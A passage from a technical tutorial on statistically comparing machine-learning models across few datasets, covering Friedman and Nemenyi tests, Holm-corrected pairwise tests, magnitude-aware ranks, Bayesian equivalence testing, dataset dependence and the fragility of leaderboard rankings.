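Removing MNIST changes the average ranks to 1.17, 1.83 and 3. The uncorrected statistic rises from 3.88 to 5.17 and the divisor becomes 0.917, so the corrected statistic is still 5.64. A dataset on which all the models tie therefore has no effect on the corrected statistic, but it lowers the uncorrected one. Without the correction, researchers who report a dataset that is too easy end up with weaker evidence that the models differ.

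The chi-square approximation is rough with so few datasets. Shuffling the ranks within each dataset in every possible way gives an exact p-value. The three informative datasets allow 108 arrangements, of which six match the observed statistic and none exceeds it, so p = 6/108 = 0.056. With these ties, even perfect agreement among the datasets can't bring the p-value down to 0.05.

The approximation happens to be close here, but it isn't always. If all four datasets had ranked the models A, B, C without ties, the approximation would have given 0.018, about four times the exact value of 0.005.

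### When models are almost tied at the ceiling

The MNIST tie in the example exists only because the scores are whole numbers. Two more decimal places could change the conclusion completely.

| MNIST scores of A, B and C | Corrected statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 95, 95 | 5.64 | 0.06 |
| 95.03, 95.01, 94.98 | 7.60 | 0.02 |
| 94.98, 95.01, 95.03 | 1.73 | 0.42 |

The best and worst of these MNIST scores differ by five images out of 10,000, or 0.05 points, while the standard error of each score is about 0.22 points. Yet this difference changes the p-value from 0.42 to 0.02. Ranking gives a meaningless gap on MNIST the same weight as a 6-point gap on CIFAR-10, so a ceiling effect distorts the comparison more when scores are nearly equal than when they are exactly equal.

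One remedy is to round the scores to a precision that sampling error and seed variance justify, and to fix that precision before looking at the ranks. Another is to call two models tied on a dataset if McNemar's test finds no significant difference between them. This rule can produce contradictions, because A may tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C.

In older collections of datasets, methods often reach the maximum score. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used set of classification problems on sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats. At least one method had already reached 100% accuracy on 12 of the archive's 85 older datasets.

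### Demšar's procedure and the Nemenyi critical difference

In 2006 Janez Demšar published a procedure that became standard in machine learning. Run the Friedman test first. If it finds a difference, use the Nemenyi test to find out which models differ. Two models differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference:

CD = q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

The value of q depends on the number of models and the significance level. For three models at the 5% level it is 2.343, so with four datasets CD = 2.343 × √(12/24) = 1.66. The widest gap in the example, between A and C, is 1.375, which is smaller than the CD. Under Demšar's procedure, this comparison would not have been made, because the Friedman test was not significant at the 5% level.

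Adding models makes the requirement stricter. With ten models on four datasets, the critical difference is 6.8 ranks, and the largest possible gap between average ranks is nine. Researchers usually present the results as a critical difference diagram, which places the models on a line by average rank and joins those that don't differ significantly.

### Why other models can change the verdict

Benavoli and colleagues object that the Nemenyi verdict on two models depends on which others are in the study. They constructed this example with 20 datasets:

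| Model | Accuracy, first ten datasets | Accuracy, last ten datasets | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 2.5 |
| C | 55% | 45% | 4.5 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 2.5 |
| E | 65% | 90% | 1.5 |

A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten datasets, so comparing those two alone gives p = 1. When all five models are compared, B's average rank is 1.5 better than A's. This exceeds the threshold of about 1.4, so B counts as significantly better. The gap arises because C, D and E all fall between A and B on the first ten datasets, putting B four ranks ahead, while none of them do on the last ten, where A is only one rank ahead.

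This can easily happen by accident. A typical paper compares its new method with a rival and with several weaker versions of the new method, to show that each component helps. The rival finishes one place ahead of the new method when it wins a dataset, but may finish behind all the weaker versions too when it loses. If there are three such versions and the rival finishes behind all of them whenever it loses, an even split of wins gives the new method an average rank of 1.5 and the rival an average rank of 3.

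Extra models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, Benavoli and colleagues drew the scores of two models from distributions whose averages were 1.5 standard deviations apart. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time. After they added three much better models, the mean-ranks test (the comparison of average ranks behind Nemenyi's procedure) detected it only 4.6% of the time. The extra models didn't change the gap between the original two, but increasing the number of models from two to five multiplied the threshold for detecting a difference by √5.

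The same instability appears in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. One pair of classifiers was judged significantly different in seven of the ten possible groups of four that contained both. A Wilcoxon test on the pair gives p = 0.0002 regardless of the group.

### Pairwise tests with Holm's correction

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a separate Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair of models, with a correction for the number of tests. Dau and colleagues made the same switch for their archive. They used Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's:

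1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. That pair and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

Three models make three pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.0167, which requires at least seven datasets. Ten models make 45 pairs and require at least 11 datasets. Researchers can get by with fewer datasets if they decide in advance to compare only their own model with each rival, which reduces the 45 tests to nine.

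This procedure doesn't fully remove the influence of other models, because they can change a pair's significance threshold even though they don't change its p-value. Suppose one of three pairs has p = 0.02. If the other two have larger p-values, its threshold is 0.0167 and the difference is not significant. If the other two both have p = 0.001, Holm's procedure tests them first, and the remaining pair is significant at its threshold of 0.05.

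*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) shows that this happens with published results for time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one weak method in the study with another swapped the order of two stronger methods and made the difference between them statistically significant. Adding a deliberately weakened copy of a method had a similar effect.

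The Multiple Comparison Matrix is a table of pairwise results that emphasises descriptive comparisons over significance tests. The entry for each pair stays the same whichever other models a study includes. With four or five datasets, the matrix is probably the most useful option, because significance tests have almost no power and a reader can see every win, loss and tie.

### Ranks that take account of the size of a gap

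Ordinary ranks treat a win by 0.01 points like a win by 20. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, propose magnitude-aware ranks, which multiply each model's rank on a dataset by a weight:

weight = (best score − worst score) / (model's score − worst score)

On Fashion-MNIST, where the example scores for A, B and C are 80, 79 and 77, A's weight is 3/3 = 1 and B's is 3/2 = 1.5. C is the worst model, so the formula would divide by zero. Its weight is therefore the largest other weight plus the largest step between the other weights, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The weighted ranks are 1, 3 and 6.

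In one of six synthetic tests, a method beats its rival by 45 points on 20 datasets and loses by one point on another 20. Ordinary ranks tie the two methods, while magnitude-aware ranks place the first higher. A user who wants to avoid large failures would probably prefer the first method too.

For robustness on small images, however, the method handles ties and near-ties poorly. It gives no weight when every model ties, as on MNIST in the example, because the best and worst scores are equal. Near-ties are a problem because the weights depend only on relative gaps, so scores of 95.03, 95.02 and 95.00 get the same weights as 80, 79 and 77.

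Other models still affect the comparison. If C scored 20% on Fashion-MNIST instead of 77%, B's weight would fall from 1.5 to 1.02 and its weighted rank from 3 to about 2. Rajabinasab and colleagues advise using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction for strict decisions about significance. Their evidence so far comes from artificial scenarios with 40 datasets each, ten times as many as in the example.

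Ranks that ignore the size of a gap are harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a suite of 24 language tasks, the median was 22 tasks when the leaderboard used the average share of rivals beaten, but 13 when it used the average score. A huge gain on one dataset can raise an average score a lot, but in a ranking it can only move the model to first place on that dataset.

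### "No difference shown" and "shown to be equivalent"

A Wilcoxon test comparing A and C gives a p-value of 0.25, although C is 3 to 6 points worse on three of the four datasets. The test had too little data to establish a difference, so the result does not show that the two models are equally robust.

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, criticise reading a non-significant result as evidence of equality. Their examples compare two simple classifiers by repeatedly training and testing them on each dataset. Two datasets gave almost the same p-value, 0.62 and 0.60, but the differences between the classifiers varied much more on the second, so it was weaker evidence that they were alike. On a third dataset, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 results instead of 15, although nearly all the differences were smaller than one percentage point.

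To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter. Smaller differences make up the region of practical equivalence, which runs from −1 to +1 if the threshold is one point. A confidence interval for the difference supports equivalence if it lies entirely inside this region and is inconclusive if it extends beyond it.

The two networks in the McNemar example were 0.3 points apart. When they disagreed on 630 images, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 0.8 points. The difference was therefore not significant, and the interval supports equivalence to within one point but not to within half a point. When they disagreed on only 90 images, the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the networks were significantly different but still practically equivalent to within one point.

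*Time for a Change* recommends Bayesian tests, which estimate the probability of each conclusion directly. Such a test starts from a prior, which describes what differences are plausible before seeing the results, and updates it with the data. With a region of practical equivalence, a margin within which differences are too small to matter, the test gives three probabilities that add up to 1: that the first model is better by more than the margin, that the two are practically equivalent, and that the second is better by more than the margin. Unlike a p-value, these probabilities can provide positive evidence for a practical tie.

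Whether two models count as tied depends on the margin, and the same margin can be a larger share of the remaining errors on one dataset than on another. One percentage point is a fifth of the remaining errors for a model at 95% accuracy on MNIST, but about a forty-fourth for one at 56% on CIFAR-10. With only four datasets, the prior also strongly influences the result, so a researcher should check whether the conclusion holds under a different prior.

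### Datasets that are not independent

The Wilcoxon and Friedman tests assume that the datasets are independent, but the usual five are not. Fashion-MNIST uses MNIST's format, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection, and SVHN has the same ten digit classes as MNIST.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that whichever model wins on MNIST also wins on Fashion-MNIST, and whichever wins on one CIFAR dataset also wins on the other. Five wins out of five are then only three independent results. One model would win all five by chance 25% of the time, rather than the 6.3% calculated for five independent results. Adding ImageNet for a sixth win would give a nominal p-value of 3.1%, but the true probability would be 12.5%.

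In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence about how far rankings carry over, although they ranked attacks, not models. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss and the method of taking steps, and recombined these into 576 attacks. For each attack, they plotted a network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation, then ranked the attacks by how closely each curve followed the lowest accuracy any of the 576 achieved at each size.

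One study compared rankings across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and four datasets of phishing websites, network traffic and malware. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Under L∞ attacks, the MNIST ranking carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, and so did the ranking from one network-traffic dataset to another. The CIFAR-10 ranking did not match that of any other dataset under any norm.

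For comparing attacks under L∞, testing on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gives little more information than testing on either alone, even though networks score very differently on the two. It is unknown whether rankings of defences behave the same way. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute CIFAR-10's odd behaviour to its larger images, but the datasets also differ in content and pixel values. Their study included neither SVHN nor CIFAR-100, which might have helped to separate these causes.

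Adversarial training also changed how the attacks ranked. On MNIST with an L2 budget, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. A study that chooses its attack on one dataset or one kind of network, then uses it everywhere, may be using a weak attack for some of its results. The ranking of models on a dataset can also change with the budget ε.

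No statistical test can correct for choosing datasets because they gave the desired result. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless method that discards the first quarter of every sequence. It beat the baseline on all 20 hand-picked datasets, a result that would give a p-value of about two in a million in a Wilcoxon test. Across all 85 datasets, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on the other 66. Researchers who report results on three of the five small image datasets should say why they left out the other two.

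### Fragile rankings on ten leaderboards

Leaderboards with more datasets have similar problems. Oh (2026), in *Position*, analysed ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech, video, tabular data and time series, using up to 20 of the top models on each. For every pair, he took the model with the better average score and applied three checks:

- Effect size: the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across datasets should exceed 0.2.
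- Win rate: the model should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Breakdown point: it should take the removal of more than 20% of the datasets to eliminate the lead.

A pair counted as fragile if it failed any of the three. In the invented example, A's lead over C passes them all. Its lead over B has an effect size of 0.78 and a breakdown point of 50%, but A wins on only two of the four datasets, so the pair is fragile. (The win rate counts a tie as a failure to win, so datasets at their ceiling make a leader look less consistent.)

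The table gives the results for five of the leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Pairs with Wilcoxon p < 0.05 | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 57 | 75% | 39% |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 9% | 46% |
| TabArena, multiclass (tabular) | 8 | 7% | 59% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (time series) | 72 | 58% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (time series) | 72 | 65% | 75% |

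On each of the ten leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of model pairs were fragile. On the two leaderboards with eight datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in fewer than 10% of pairs, even without correcting for 190 comparisons. A small-image robustness study that draws on the usual datasets has at most five to test on.

Rankings were still fragile with more datasets. TSFM-Bench had more fragile pairs than the eight-dataset leaderboards, and the figure rose when the same models were scored on the same data by squared error, which gives more weight to a few very bad results. On HELM MMLU, Oh found similar failure rates with anywhere from seven to 57 subjects. He argues that tasks in a benchmark often share sources and design choices, so adding similar tasks provides little independent evidence.

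The fragility rates depend on the thresholds and on the rule that failing one check is enough to count as fragile. They are high partly because top models score close together; on HELM MMLU, the rate fell as Oh included more lower-ranked models. None of the ten leaderboards measures adversarial robustness, and they come from only seven sources, so the percentages don't transfer to RobustBench or to the small image datasets. The three checks can still be used there, and anyone with a table of robust accuracies can calculate them without running another attack. When a model's lead is narrow or inconsistent, Oh suggests saying that it ranks first on a benchmark and reporting its win rate and effect size, instead of calling it the state of the art.
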